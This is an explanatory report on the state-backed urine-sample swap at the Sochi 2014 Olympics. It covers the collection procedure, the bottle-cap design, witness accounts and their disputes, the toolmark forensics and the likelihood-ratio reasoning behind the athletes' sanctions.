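# Sample tampering at the Sochi 2014 Olympics and the integrity of archived test evidence

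## How does an anti-doping sample work, and what was the bottle meant to guarantee?

According to investigators for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), Russian officials at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi opened urine sample bottles that should have shown if anyone had opened them, replaced the contents with clean urine from the same athletes and closed the bottles again. The finding comes from *The Independent Person Report* (2016), the first of two reports by Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate. Russian officials have admitted wrongdoing by individuals but never a state doping system. Yuri Chizhov and Grigory Krotov, who worked in the Sochi laboratory, denied under questioning that anyone there swapped samples. Their testimony is in *CAS 2017/A/5379 Alexander Legkov v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport's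 ruling on a Russian skier's appeal.

The main actors are these:

- WADA writes the rules for drug testing in sport and accredits the laboratories that do it.
- The International Olympic Committee (IOC) ran doping control at the Games and later sanctioned the athletes.
- The Sochi laboratory analysed the samples from the Games. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, who also headed the Moscow laboratory, left Russia in 2015 and became the chief witness to the swap.
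- The Russian Ministry of Sport directed and oversaw the manipulation, on McLaren's finding.
- The FSB, Russia's federal security service, developed the method of removing the bottle caps, again on McLaren's finding.
- The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) hears appeals in sporting disputes, among them those of 39 Russian athletes whom the IOC had sanctioned over Sochi.

### From the athlete to the laboratory

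In a doping test, an official watches the athlete give a urine sample. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Testing* (2011), which applied at Sochi, requires the official to be of the athlete's own sex, to have an unobstructed view of the urine leaving the body, and to keep the urine in sight until it is sealed. The athlete chooses a collection vessel, and later a kit of two bottles, and checks that the seals are intact and the code numbers match. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *The Urine Sample Collection Procedure* advises competitors that nobody else should handle the sample unless the athlete asks for help.

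The athlete then pours at least 30 millilitres of the urine into the bottle marked B and at least 60 into the bottle marked A, and closes both. The doping control officer, who runs the session, uses the little urine left in the vessel to measure specific gravity, the density of the urine relative to water. A reading of 1.005 or more on a refractometer, an optical instrument, means the urine is concentrated enough to analyse. If the reading is lower, the athlete normally has to wait and provide another sample.

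Maxim Verevkin, an official of the Russian anti-doping agency who managed a doping control station at Sochi, described much the same sequence to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. He added that the officer made sure the bottles were closed as tightly as possible and that the athlete turned both upside down to check the seal.

The doping control form records the athlete's name, date of birth and sport, any medication the athlete declares, any irregularity in the session, the code number of the bottles and the specific gravity of the urine. The athlete and the officer both sign it, and the athlete leaves with a copy.

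The World Anti-Doping Agency forbids anyone to send the laboratory a document that identifies the athlete, so the analysts receive a code number and a few details, such as the athlete's sex and sport and the type of test. Alexander Legkov, the skier in the CAS case, gave sample number 2890803 on 23 February 2014 after winning the 50-kilometre race. (The IOC later disqualified Legkov, and CAS cleared him.) Without a name, an analyst has no easy way to favour or harm a competitor. But anyone who has both the form and the bottle can identify an athlete's urine, so the two must be kept apart. In McLaren's account, athletes in the scheme secretly sent pictures of their forms to people who passed the details on to the laboratory.

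Every handover between the station and the laboratory needs a record, from officer to courier and from courier to laboratory. If receipt is not confirmed, or if something may have happened to the sample on the way, the organisation responsible for the test must review the records and consider voiding the sample.

### Why the B sample stays in the freezer

The laboratory opens bottle A and screens the urine. If the result is suspicious, it runs a second, confirmatory analysis of A. If that is also positive, the athlete can demand an analysis of B and attend the opening of the bottle. The B analysis protects the athlete because an error in handling A is unlikely to recur in a bottle that has stayed sealed.

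When the A sample is clean, the B sample usually stays sealed and goes into storage. This happened at Sochi, where none of the samples from the 39 athletes who later appealed to CAS tested positive during the Games. Laboratories had to keep samples for at least 90 days, according to *The Independent Person Report*, but sports bodies can have them kept for much longer. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Testing (IST)* provides for ten years of storage. An organisation that discards a stored sample sooner without reanalysing it must record why.

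Under the 2027 rules, reasons for keeping a sample include medals, records, unexpected performances and the prospect of new or better detection methods. The last is the main argument for long storage. Traces of a steroid that were below the limit of detection in 2014 may be easy to find with a more sensitive instrument some years later, so an athlete who knows this cannot treat a clean result as final.

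The argument assumes that the stored urine is still the urine the athlete gave. If a laboratory only reports a positive sample as negative, the incriminating urine remains in storage, where a later examiner can find it. McLaren found that Rodchenkov faced this problem in December 2014, when WADA announced that it would remove stored samples from the Moscow laboratory. If the laboratory instead swaps the urine for clean urine, no future test will find banned substances in it, and the only question left for a later examiner is whether somebody opened the bottle.

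By the time a sample is retested, the officer who watched the athlete provide it has long since left, and few people will remember one session among thousands. The remaining evidence is the form, which links the sample's number to the athlete's name, and the sealed bottle, which is supposed to show that the contents have not changed. The bottle must rule out both that someone removed evidence of doping and that someone added a drug to ruin a clean athlete.

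To retest a sample, the laboratory also has to break the original seal to reach the urine. In its specification for sample kits, Britain's anti-doping agency, UKAD (2023), asks for bottles that a laboratory can reseal with a new, separately numbered tamper-evident seal, so that the remaining urine can go back into storage.

### The BEREG-KIT

The bottles at Sochi were BEREG-KITs, made by the Swiss company Berlinger. Christophe Champod, a professor of forensic science at the University of Lausanne whom the IOC engaged to examine them, explained their construction to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The glass container has a screw thread at the top and a glass ring with four moulded teeth below it. The plastic cap holds a plastic seal, a stainless-steel spring and a toothed metal ring. A removable red ring prevents anyone from closing the bottle by accident before use.

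To close the bottle, the athlete takes off the red ring and screws the cap down. The spring pushes the metal ring onto the glass teeth, and the two sets of teeth form a ratchet, like the one in a cable tie. They click past each other as the cap is tightened and lock together if anyone tries to unscrew it.

The cap has 12 faces, six flat and six curved, and clicks 12 times per full turn, or once every 30 degrees. It is tightest at 15 clicks, or one and a quarter turns. By the manufacturer's instructions, the bottle counts as sealed, meaning that urine will not leak out, at 5 to 7 clicks, or roughly half a turn. A bottle can therefore be watertight and locked before its cap is fully tightened. The gap between plastic and glass narrows as the cap goes down, so a cap that is not fully tightened leaves more room for a tool.

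WADA's testing standard at the time required the officer to check that the athlete had sealed the bottles properly, but it did not specify how far the cap had to turn or how many clicks it had to make. Andrey Knyazev, who managed another of the Sochi stations, testified that a bottle could not be left partly closed there, because the athlete closed it as far as it would go and the officer then checked it.

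According to Berlinger's current product page, the only way to open the bottle is to break or cut the cap in two with an opening tool. A destroyed cap therefore shows that someone has opened the bottle, and an inspector who finds an undamaged cap locked onto the glass concludes that nobody has. That conclusion is sound only if nobody can force the metal ring up over the glass teeth and remove the cap in one piece.

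### Tamper evidence and custody

A tamper-proof container is one that nobody can open without authority, but no real container can keep out a person with enough time, skill and equipment. A tamper-resistant container is only slow or difficult to open. A tamper-evident container may be very easy to open, but opening it leaves a trace that an inspector can find. For example, the paper strip across the lid of a jar tears easily, and a torn strip is good evidence that someone has removed the lid.

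The BEREG-KIT's steel and glass teeth make it hard to force open, but at the time of Sochi the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) required a tamper-evident seal. WADA's *International Standard for Testing*, in the revision dated December 2025, defines equipment as tamper-evident if it has indicators or barriers which, once breached or missing, "can provide visible evidence" of tampering. McLaren's experts removed caps without leaving anything an untrained person could see, but under magnification they found signs of tampering in caps from Sochi. A tamper-evident seal is therefore useful only if someone inspects the cap with a suitable instrument and knows what an undisturbed one looks like. For a B bottle whose A sample was clean, that inspection may come years later or never.

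Chain of custody is the documented record of who held an item, when and under what conditions, from collection to test. The World Anti-Doping Agency standard that applied at Sochi defined it more narrowly, as the sequence of people or organisations responsible for a sample from when the athlete provides it until the laboratory receives it. A separate standard covers what happens to the sample inside the laboratory.

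The custodian is the person or body that holds the evidence between collection and a later test, and need not be its owner. Under WADA's rules, a sample belongs to the organisation that initiated the test. At the Games that was the IOC, but Rodchenkov's laboratory held the bottles.

Custody records help protect against loss and outsiders because they show where an item was and whom to question. They offer much less protection against a dishonest custodian. If a bottle spends the night in the laboratory where it belongs, its record is flawless even if someone tampers with it there. The seal is then the only safeguard, unless outside observers are watching. A custodian is also better placed than a thief to defeat the seal, since he holds the bottles lawfully and can practise on spare kits. At Sochi, if McLaren is right, the custodian also had the help of a state security service.

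### Timeline

Most of the dates up to 2017 are from the chronology that the Court of Arbitration for Sport set out in the Legkov award.

- **February 2014:** The Sochi Games run from 7 to 23 February. Russia comes first in the medal table with 33 medals, 13 of them gold, after finishing eleventh in Vancouver in 2010.
- **December 2014:** A German television channel broadcasts a documentary about organised doping in Russian athletics. WADA appoints an Independent Commission, with McLaren as one of its three members.
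- **November 2015:** The commission reports widespread cheating in Russian athletics, with the help of coaches, doctors and laboratory staff.
- **May 2016:** The American programme *60 Minutes* and *The New York Times* publish allegations about Sochi, with Rodchenkov as the primary source. On 19 May WADA appoints McLaren to investigate them.
- **July 2016:** McLaren delivers his first report after 57 days of work. The IOC sets up a commission under Samuel Schmid, a former president of Switzerland, to establish the facts for its own proceedings.
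- **December 2016:** McLaren delivers his second report. The IOC appoints another commission, under Denis Oswald, to judge individual athletes.
- **November and December 2017:** The Oswald commission disqualifies Legkov and other Russian athletes from their Sochi events and bars them from future Olympics. The Schmid commission confirms that tampering took place, but finds no independent evidence that the highest state authority knew of it.
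- **February 2018:** CAS decides the 39 appeals, clearing some of the athletes and confirming violations by others.
- **September 2020:** CAS decides three further appeals, by Russian biathletes.

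## How was urine swapped at the Sochi laboratory?

The fullest account of the swap comes from Grigory Rodchenkov, who says he ran it and described it step by step for the Schmid Commission in *Affidavit of Dr. Grigory M. Rodchenkov*. McLaren (2016) gives much the same sequence in *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, relying heavily on interviews with Rodchenkov but also using emails, recovered files, forensic tests and confidential witnesses. Rodchenkov did not see every step, and Yuri Chizhov, whom he names as his main helper at Sochi, denies that any of it happened.

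### Why the laboratory needed a swap

The Moscow laboratory already had an easier way to hide doping. According to *The Independent Person Report*, from 2011 the laboratory reported every positive screening result, with the athlete's name, to Yuri Nagornykh, the deputy minister of sport, who replied "SAVE" or "QUARANTINE". If he replied "SAVE", staff entered a negative result in WADA's database and falsified the laboratory's own records to match. McLaren called this the Disappearing Positive Methodology.

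The method was safe only while the laboratory controlled the bottles, could later destroy them, and let no outsider see the screening results. At Sochi, foreign specialists and observers would be working in the building, and McLaren concluded that their presence made it necessary to swap the urine.

Rodchenkov had also developed a mixture of three steroids (oxandrolone, metenolone and trenbolone) in alcohol, known as the Duchess cocktail, which athletes swirled in the mouth. After testing it on himself in 2011, he concluded that it became undetectable in urine within three to five days. An athlete who stopped in time was therefore fairly safe from detection. Swapping urine removed the remaining risk and also protected anyone who kept taking the mixture up to or during the Games.

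### Why the B bottle was the hard part

To test an A sample, the laboratory crushes the bottle's cap, takes out some urine and closes the bottle with a stopper. Anyone inside the laboratory can then replace the rest without leaving a suspicious trace. The B bottle has to stay locked, and if only the A urine is replaced, anyone who later tests the B urine will find the drugs.

Rodchenkov told McLaren that in September 2012 WADA asked the Moscow laboratory to send both bottles of 67 samples to Lausanne. He knew that samples from ten of the athletes contained drugs, and he had clean urine for eight of them. That evening he replaced the urine in eight A bottles, but he could not open the B bottles without destroying their caps. He therefore added water, salt, sediment or instant coffee granules to the clean urine where needed, so that it matched the density and appearance of the urine in the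 B bottles.

Rodchenkov had no clean urine for the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, so he used an earlier, less contaminated sample of hers. The Lausanne laboratory found oxandrolone in both her bottles. In December 2012 she wrote to WADA, alleging that someone had swapped the A samples and asking it to test all the B bottles, but WADA did not test them. In March 2013 the Lausanne laboratory destroyed all 67 samples, although WADA had asked it to keep them. The laboratory blamed an administrative misunderstanding. WADA's Independent Commission did not accept that explanation but had no evidence to pursue the matter. Two other whistleblowers largely supported Rodchenkov's account, but the samples that could have confirmed or refuted it no longer exist.

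The FSB had been working on the caps since 2011, and McLaren found that the affair of the 67 samples made the work more urgent. Rodchenkov says that in February 2013 the FSB officer Evgeny Blokhin reported that his team had succeeded. According to Rodchenkov, he gave Blokhin two bottles of contaminated urine and got them back three or four days later with the caps off. McLaren also dates the first success to February 2013 and describes a test on samples from two cyclists, but he places the FSB's work inside the Moscow laboratory.

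No witness McLaren interviewed had seen the team remove a cap. Rodchenkov told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that he had seen a table of instruments resembling a dentist's tools. He understood, partly from conversations with Blokhin, that the team replaced the toothed ring and spring inside each cap. He noticed no change in the bottles that came back. McLaren's own experts managed to remove caps, which shows that it is physically possible but not which method the FSB used.

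Access to the B bottle also made it possible to incriminate an innocent athlete. Rodchenkov says that Nagornykh asked him in April 2013 to put a banned drug into the sample of a Ukrainian biathlete, a rival of the Russian team. Rodchenkov says he talked Nagornykh out of it by explaining that a later test would find the drug without its metabolites, the products the body makes when it breaks the drug down. He concedes that this is not true of every drug.

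### Rehearsals in 2013

McLaren found that the Moscow laboratory and the FSB tried the method at two competitions in Russia before the Olympics. The first was the Universiade, an international student games, in Kazan in July 2013. The laboratory sent the ministry a daily schedule of positive results, and the final version lists 32 athletes, 17 of them Russian. All 17 received a SAVE instruction, and WADA's database shows a negative result for each. These records are evidence of false reporting. McLaren described the swapping of B samples at Kazan as limited. He relied on Rodchenkov's account of it because the Moscow laboratory had destroyed the samples.

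The second rehearsal followed the athletics World Championships in Moscow in August 2013. The international athletics federation wanted the samples sent to Lausanne, and Rodchenkov says he replaced the urine in both bottles for four or five athletes before the laboratory shipped them. He could choose when to do this after the Moscow event, but at Sochi he would have to do it overnight during the Games.

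### The urine bank and the Duchess List

To swap a sample, the organisers needed clean urine from the same athlete, because a DNA test could reveal anyone else's. Rodchenkov says collection began in about March 2013. Irina Rodionova, an official at the sports ministry's Center of Sports Preparation, worked with coaches and team doctors to get about 75 winter athletes to save urine from periods when it should have contained no drugs. Each filled five to seven bottles. McLaren reports up to four or five samples per athlete and dates the collection to between late 2013 and February 2014.

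The athletes froze urine in Coca-Cola, juice and baby-food bottles and sent it to Moscow in plastic bags. Rodionova or her colleague Alexey Velikodny took the bottles to the Moscow laboratory, where analysts checked the urine for drugs. The state athletics coach told Rodchenkov that the coach of the race walker Yelena Lashmanova had skipped such a check. Her coach had feared that a permitted medicine would cause a positive test, so he had substituted stored urine, which turned out to contain a banned drug.

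Some evidence besides Rodchenkov's word supports the claim that clean urine was collected. Witnesses told McLaren that staff in Moscow had grown used to handling urine from Coke bottles. However, the laboratory also used such bottles for "washout" tests, which measured how quickly drugs were leaving an athlete's body. According to Rodchenkov, the staff who checked the clean urine apparently did not know its purpose.

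The FSB took the clean urine, which Rodchenkov estimated at about 500 samples, to a building it called its Command Center, roughly 100 metres from the Sochi laboratory. Rodchenkov inspected the freezers there on 1 February 2014. He told McLaren that three or four large freezers held shopping bags marked with the athletes' surnames. In his affidavit, he adds that the bags were disorganised and that he told Blokhin to sort them by sport and surname. He first wrote that he had made a full inventory, but later said he had looked through many of the bags but not all.

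He also needed to know whose samples to swap. On 8 January 2014, he says, he warned Nagornykh and Rodionova that the nights would be short and asked how many athletes they meant to protect. Velikodny then used information from Rodionova to compile the Duchess List, a spreadsheet naming 37 athletes, and sent it to him on 21 January. McLaren calls them "protected athletes", whose samples the laboratory was to swap without a separate order for each.

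The list changed as the Games approached. Rodionova agreed to drop three athletes because they had been training in the United States, and Rodchenkov says she later added the whole women's ice hockey team. He doubted that the bank contained clean urine for the hockey players. The list is therefore evidence of a plan made before the Games rather than a record of the samples later opened.

### A night in the laboratory

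Preparation for the swap began at the doping control station. According to Rodchenkov, the athlete or a companion photographed the completed doping control form and sent the picture to Rodionova, who forwarded it to him. Helpers at the stations sent a second copy to the laboratory as a check. Rodchenkov used the pictures to compile a table he called "Catch of the Day", listing each athlete's name, bottle number, and the density and total volume of the urine.

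At the hearing he admitted that he did not know who had sent the forms to Rodionova, and he told the arbitrators that his written account described the plan. McLaren could not explain how Rodionova learned in advance which athletes would be tested each day. Rodchenkov says that an official of the Sochi organising committee passed on the IOC's testing schedule.

In the early evening, Blokhin brought the chosen bags from the Command Center to room 124, an operations room outside the laboratory's secure zone, where the urine thawed. McLaren writes that the urine had to thaw naturally because heat could degrade it, but Rodchenkov told the court that he sometimes stood the bottles in warm water to save time.

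Chizhov then measured the clean urine's density with the same model of instrument as the control stations used. If the urine was less dense than the form showed, he added salt. If it was denser, he added distilled water. He made no adjustment if the difference was 0.002 or less. Urine from months earlier would rarely match by chance, and the athlete had a signed copy of the original reading, so a mismatch could have exposed the swap. The added salt could also leave evidence, which investigators later looked for.

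At about one in the morning, an official in the Olympic Village telephoned to say that the day's samples were on their way. Rodchenkov and Chizhov walked through the building to make sure that the foreigners had left. What followed, on Rodchenkov's account, was this:

1. Evgeny Kudryavtsev, head of the reception section, received the samples and recorded the volume in each bottle. He wheeled the B bottles into the storage room and slipped the ones on Rodchenkov's table into his coat.
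2. He took the A bottles to room 125, inside the secure zone, and crushed their caps as he would for an ordinary test. He then passed both bottles of each chosen sample through a hole in the wall to room 124.
3. Blokhin carried the B bottles to the Command Center and returned one to two hours later. Each cap was loose but intact, and its number still matched the bottle.
4. Chizhov emptied and washed the bottles. Rodchenkov refilled them with the prepared urine to the recorded volumes, put the crushed cap back on each A bottle and screwed the original cap back onto each B bottle.
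5. Chizhov passed the bottles back through the hole. Kudryavtsev left the A bottles in room 125 and returned the B bottles to storage.

The next morning, the laboratory ran the normal test on the A urine. Its staff could honestly report a negative result because the urine was clean. Rodchenkov destroyed his table after each session and deleted the photographs from his phone. He estimated that the team swapped about 100 bottles during the Games, between two and 12 a night.

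The hole is one of the better documented parts of the story. Rodchenkov says Chizhov had it drilled in autumn 2013 and a plastic cover made it look like a disused power socket. A piece of furniture stood in front of it during the day. Rodchenkov gave the Schmid Commission photographs of it from both sides. He says WADA's observers inspected the laboratory on 6 February 2014 and did not find the hole.

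### How the scheme defeated each safeguard

| Safeguard | How the scheme got round it | People it needed | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous bottle numbers | Photographs of the forms linked names to numbers | Athletes or companions; station staff; Rodionova | Rodchenkov says he received the pictures but does not know who sent them to Rodionova |
| Recorded density | Salt or water brought the clean urine to the reading on the form | Chizhov, with an instrument from the organising committee | Rodchenkov; Chizhov denies knowing how to do it |
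| Secure area | Staff passed bottles through the hole | Kudryavtsev, who had access to the B storage room | Rodchenkov, with photographs of the hole |
| Seal on the B bottle | The FSB removed the caps and returned them for reuse | Blokhin's team | Rodchenkov saw open bottles come back; no known witness saw the opening |
| Outside observers | The team worked after they had left, in a room outside the secure area | Rodchenkov, as director of the laboratory | Rodchenkov |

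No single group could have swapped the samples. Laboratory staff had access to the bottles but needed the FSB to remove the B caps in a reusable condition. The FSB, in turn, needed the forms to tell whose urine was in each bottle. Blokhin also needed a reason to be in the building, and McLaren reports that he posed as a maintenance engineer and had clearance for a rear exit.

The reliance on insiders also limits how much outsiders can confirm. Rodchenkov told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that he had never seen an athlete take the cocktail, give clean urine for the bank or tamper with a sample. He witnessed the night work in room 124 himself, but his account of what the athletes did relies on what other people told him or on the plan as he understood it.

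### What the Russian witnesses disputed

Chizhov and his colleague Grigory Krotov both denied any swap. Chizhov also told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that he did not know how to adjust the density of urine. Rodchenkov called this a lie and said that Chizhov was a certified doping control officer who knew how to measure density. Knowing how to measure density does not mean knowing how to change it, but the method Rodchenkov describes needs only salt, water and repeated measurement, so it would have been easy to learn.

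The station manager Andrey Knyazev said that no bottle could be left partly closed. If he was right, the FSB would have had to open bottles whose caps were fully tightened. His evidence makes it harder to believe that the bottles were opened, but does not rule it out.

The athletes' lawyers also challenged the timetable. Rodchenkov had written that a WADA observer, Thierry Boghossian, stayed late in the laboratory on two nights and that, by good luck, there was nothing to swap on either. The lawyers argued that the scheme, if real, would have required swapping every night. Rodchenkov replied that he remembered a limited number of nights on which he did not take part, an answer the arbitrators described as not particularly clear.

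His 2014 diary also appears to contradict his account. It shows him going to bed between eleven and midnight on all but two or three nights of the Games, although the samples arrived at the laboratory only after one. He replied that he had written false bedtimes because Blokhin was nervous about the diary. The affidavit similarly says that Blokhin saw him writing and told him to leave out critical details. It also cites entries that fit his story, including a return home at five in the morning after a busy night on 17 February. He may have falsified the bedtimes for the reason he gives, but a diary containing entries he admits to inventing is weak support for his account.

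McLaren heard little from the people whom Rodchenkov accused. For his first report he did not seek interviews with anyone living in Russia, including officials, because, according to *The Independent Person Report*, he had little time, witnesses in the earlier inquiry had been afraid to talk, and meetings with officials had brought little benefit. One government representative sent him a long unsolicited statement. Before his second report he met the new minister of sport and the head of a Russian public anti-doping commission. His case therefore relies heavily on the forensic tests, which do not depend on anyone's testimony. The arbitrators later judged for themselves how far to believe Rodchenkov.

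### How high did responsibility go?

McLaren wrote in July 2016 that the Moscow laboratory worked within a "State-dictated failsafe system". In December he described an "institutional conspiracy" among athletes, officials of the Ministry of Sport and the bodies under it, and the FSB. He also repeated the July phrase among the key findings of his first report, which he said remained unchanged.

The Schmid Commission treated McLaren's move away from "State-dictated" as confirmation of its own finding about the highest state authority. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the commission found many references to involvement at the level of the minister of sport, but no independent and impartial evidence of involvement at any higher level. It held the Russian institutions administratively or legally responsible, but could not establish with certainty who had started or led the scheme.

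The dispute, including Russian officials' refusal to admit a state doping system, is partly about what "the state" means. A ministry and a security service are both part of the state, so a conspiracy between them is state involvement in the ordinary sense. The commission lacked proof that the president or prime minister ordered the conspiracy or knew of it, but that does not clear the ministry.

Rodchenkov claims direct knowledge only up to the level of the minister, Vitaly Mutko. He says that at a meeting in Sochi on 3 February 2014 Nagornykh gave Mutko a printed copy of the Duchess List, and that he himself told Mutko some details of the scheme. Five days later Mutko summoned him and, to his surprise, did not ask about the swapping. He also says that Nagornykh approved five research contracts worth a combined 56 million roubles to pay for the preparations. An annual report that Rodchenkov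 supplied lists the contracts, but the evidence that the money was meant for the scheme is his own statement.

He says few documents exist because nobody addressed a sensitive memorandum to a senior official by name, so that the official could later deny having seen it. If he is right, the documentary evidence independent of him that the commission required would be scarce even if the order had come from the top. But it would also be scarce if there had been no order, and his explanation cannot replace the missing evidence.

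## What did marks inside the bottle caps show?

The first physical evidence that somebody had opened the Sochi bottles came from toolmarks, the scratches and dents that a hard object leaves in a softer one. In 2016 a British examiner working for McLaren looked for them inside the caps, and in 2017 a University of Lausanne team did the same for the IOC. Both found suspicious marks, but in very different proportions of the bottles.

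### The British examination

McLaren's investigators listed 95 urine samples for testing, using the Duchess List, the names of certain Russian medal winners and other information from Rodchenkov. They had the samples moved to London from Lausanne, where they had been stored since the Games. According to McLaren's first report, a toolmarks expert examined 11 randomly chosen B bottles and found that the inside of every cap had marks of the kind an opening tool would leave.

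FasterSkier, a ski-racing news site, summarised the expert's report, which McLaren published without naming the author. The expert thought the most likely method was to slide a thin piece of metal or plastic between the lid and the side of the bottle and release the lock from within. How visible the marks are depends on what the tool is made of and how carefully it is used, and some show up only under a microscope or special lighting. The expert also took caps off unused Sochi bottles and screwed them back on. Using a microscope, the expert showed McLaren that the marks were on the inner surface of the cap, not the outer one.

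The ring and teeth that lock the bottle are underneath the cap, so a tool used to force it open has to work there. In a July 2016 interview with TASS, the Russian news agency, the Russian anti-doping specialist Nikolai Durmanov questioned why the scratches were on the inside, since forcing something open normally marks the outside. He also said that the scratches might come from some manipulation other than a swap. He was right that scratches alone don't prove a swap. They can show that a tool was inside the cap, but only tests of the urine, such as those for salt and DNA, can show that the contents changed.

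By December 2016 the expert had examined 96 B bottles from protected athletes at the Olympics and found marks in every one. Of 21 bottles from the Sochi Paralympics, 18 had marks, and sediment from leaked urine hid the inside of the other three caps.

The expert also examined 26 samples that WADA had seized from the Moscow laboratory in December 2014, all from a list of samples that Rodchenkov knew contained drugs. The caps of 25 had marks. The expert found no marks on the other cap, and did not know that Rodchenkov had told McLaren that nobody had swapped that sample. This is only one bottle, but it shows that the expert did not find tampering in every sample from a suspect source.

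The result of 96 out of 96 is harder to interpret. All the bottles came from athletes already under suspicion, and every cap picks up some marks in the factory and when the athlete screws it on. How strongly the marks suggest tampering also depends on how many caps from unsuspected athletes would look the same.

The IOC wanted firmer evidence before it punished anyone. According to its *Forensic analysis of Sochi samples* (2017), McLaren's evidence was designed to show the whole picture of organised manipulation but was insufficient to prove violations by individuals. In December 2016 the IOC therefore set up a working group to develop a method for proving individual violations. Denis Oswald, who led the commission judging the athletes, wrote in an email quoted in Around the Rings' *New Tests for Sochi Olympic Samples* that the IOC had asked Lausanne for a second, independent opinion "to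 be on the safe side".

### How the Lausanne study worked

The IOC asked Christophe Champod to develop a way to determine whether scratches on the bottles were consistent with tampering. He compared two propositions. In the first, the athlete closed the bottle according to the regular instructions, and somebody later forced it open with metal tools and resealed it with the same cap. In the second, the athlete closed it normally and nobody tampered with it in this way. Champod told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that his team had studied only the method Rodchenkov described, or one like it, and not every conceivable way of opening a bottle.

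The team first spent six months learning to open the bottles, trying about 20 tools of various shapes and materials on about 20 bottles. It wanted a tool that was easy to use and left as few marks as possible. In the final method, a device holds the bottle while the operator inserts two metal tools under the cap at separate points and lifts the ring over the glass teeth. The work took more than one person, and Champod had not assessed what marks somebody working alone would leave.

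The team then recorded the marks already on 22 new bottles of the type used at Sochi. It closed the bottles, examined them again, forced 11 open and reclosed them. Later it forced open another 10. The caps of these 21 bottles had been closed to between 6 and 11 clicks out of a possible 15.

From these bottles the team derived three classes of mark:

- **F marks** look like those that come from manufacture, at Berlinger or its suppliers.
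- **U marks** look like those that the spring, the metal ring or the glass leaves when someone closes the bottle normally.
- **T marks** look like those found after a forced opening. The tools cause some of them, and the movement of the ring or the unscrewing of the cap causes the rest.

The letters mean only that a mark's size, position, shape and direction match those of marks whose origin the team knew. Champod warned that the letters do not establish where the mark came from.

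To examine a Sochi bottle, the team photographed each of the cap's 12 faces under controlled lighting and classified every visible mark. It photographed any T marks again at high magnification, then reached a conclusion. A second team assessed the photographs without knowing the first team's conclusion. If the two teams disagreed about the bottle or particular marks, they met to settle the disagreement. Each bottle took between 8 and 12 hours.

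The bottles came in batches of 36 to 54, and each batch included extra bottles to check the examiners' work. Four were test bottles of known history. Another four were "single-blind": the Lausanne anti-doping laboratory knew which they were, but the examiners did not. Three to five more were "double-blind" bottles from the Games. The IOC chose these, and only it could identify them until the examiners had delivered all their reports on the batch.

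### What the team found

*Summary of the methodology development and the results obtained* (Champod, 2017) covers the first 127 questioned bottles. By 15 January 2018, the team had finished all 232 bottles the IOC wanted examined. The results below include the strength Champod assigned to each finding.

| Finding inside the cap | Blind bottles, November 2017 | Questioned bottles, November 2017 | Questioned bottles, January 2018 | Champod's assessment |
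|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple T marks | 0 | 25 | 36 | Over 1,000 times more probable if someone forced the bottle open |
| One or more isolated T marks | 2 | 18 | 18 | Neutral |
| No T marks | 22 | 84 | 178 | Over 10 times more probable if the bottle was closed normally |
| Total | 24 | 127 | 232 | |

All 36 bottles with multiple T marks held urine from protected athletes. The examiners also classified all 12 of the known test bottles correctly.

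Isolated marks appeared in 2 of the 24 blind bottles and 18 of the 232 questioned ones, about 8 per cent in each case, which supports the decision to treat such marks as neutral. Oddly, all 18 were among the first 127 questioned bottles. None of the last 105 had isolated marks, although 11 had multiple T marks. The later bottles may have come from a different mix of athletes, or the examiners may have changed how they handled borderline marks.

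The Lausanne study found T marks in only 54 of the 232 bottles, whereas the British expert had found marks indicative of tampering in 96. Unless many of those 96 were missing from the Lausanne set, the expert must have counted marks that Champod's team attributed to manufacture or normal closing. The Lausanne study is therefore the better guide to individual bottles, and it gives no reason to think that anyone opened most of the bottles it examined.

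### From a ratio to a probability

Champod's assessments are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a stated alternative is true. A ratio of 1,000 does not mean that there is a 99.9 per cent chance that someone opened the bottle. That chance also depends on how likely tampering seemed before anyone looked inside the cap, and the rule for combining the two is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

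odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence about a bottle, such as testimony or the athlete's place on the Duchess List, suggests a 10 per cent chance of tampering, the odds are 1 to 9. If the cap has multiple T marks, the odds become 1,000 to 9, or about 111 to 1, which is a probability of 99.1 per cent. But if nobody suspected the athlete and the chance beforehand was only 1 in 1,000, the same marks raise it to about 50 per cent.

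If a cap has no T marks, the odds that someone tampered with the bottle fall by a factor of 10. A 10 per cent chance of tampering drops to about 1 per cent, but a 90 per cent chance based on other evidence drops only to about 47 per cent. A cap without T marks therefore does not clear an athlete if the rest of the case is strong.

Forensic scientists call this approach evaluative reporting, and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes has published a recommended framework for it (ENFSI, 2015). The scientist assesses how well the findings fit each proposition. Whoever judges the case decides what the odds were before considering those findings.

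The ratio of 10 for a clean cap also depends on the skill of whoever opened the bottle. Champod's team left fewer marks as it gained experience, and it forced open only 21 bottles in the main experiments. According to McLaren, the FSB team had about a year's practice before the Games. If they were more skilled, they would have left more clean caps than Champod's team did, and a clean cap would be weaker evidence that nobody had opened the bottle. Champod did not claim that tampering always leaves recognisable T marks.

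### Where does the figure of 1,000 come from?

A ratio of 1,000 implies that fewer than one in 1,000 normally closed bottles would show multiple T marks. Champod's team had examined far fewer than 1,000 such bottles. The calculation that follows is this report's own, not Champod's or his critics'.

By November 2017 the team had examined 24 blind bottles and found multiple T marks in none of them. If the false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)²⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when *f* is 11.7 per cent. The blind bottles therefore show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If nearly every forced bottle shows multiple T marks, the likelihood ratio could be as low as about 8.

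The difference matters most when there is little other evidence:

| Chance of tampering before the examination | After multiple T marks, if the ratio is 1,000 | After multiple T marks, if the ratio is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 7% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 47% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 98.6% |

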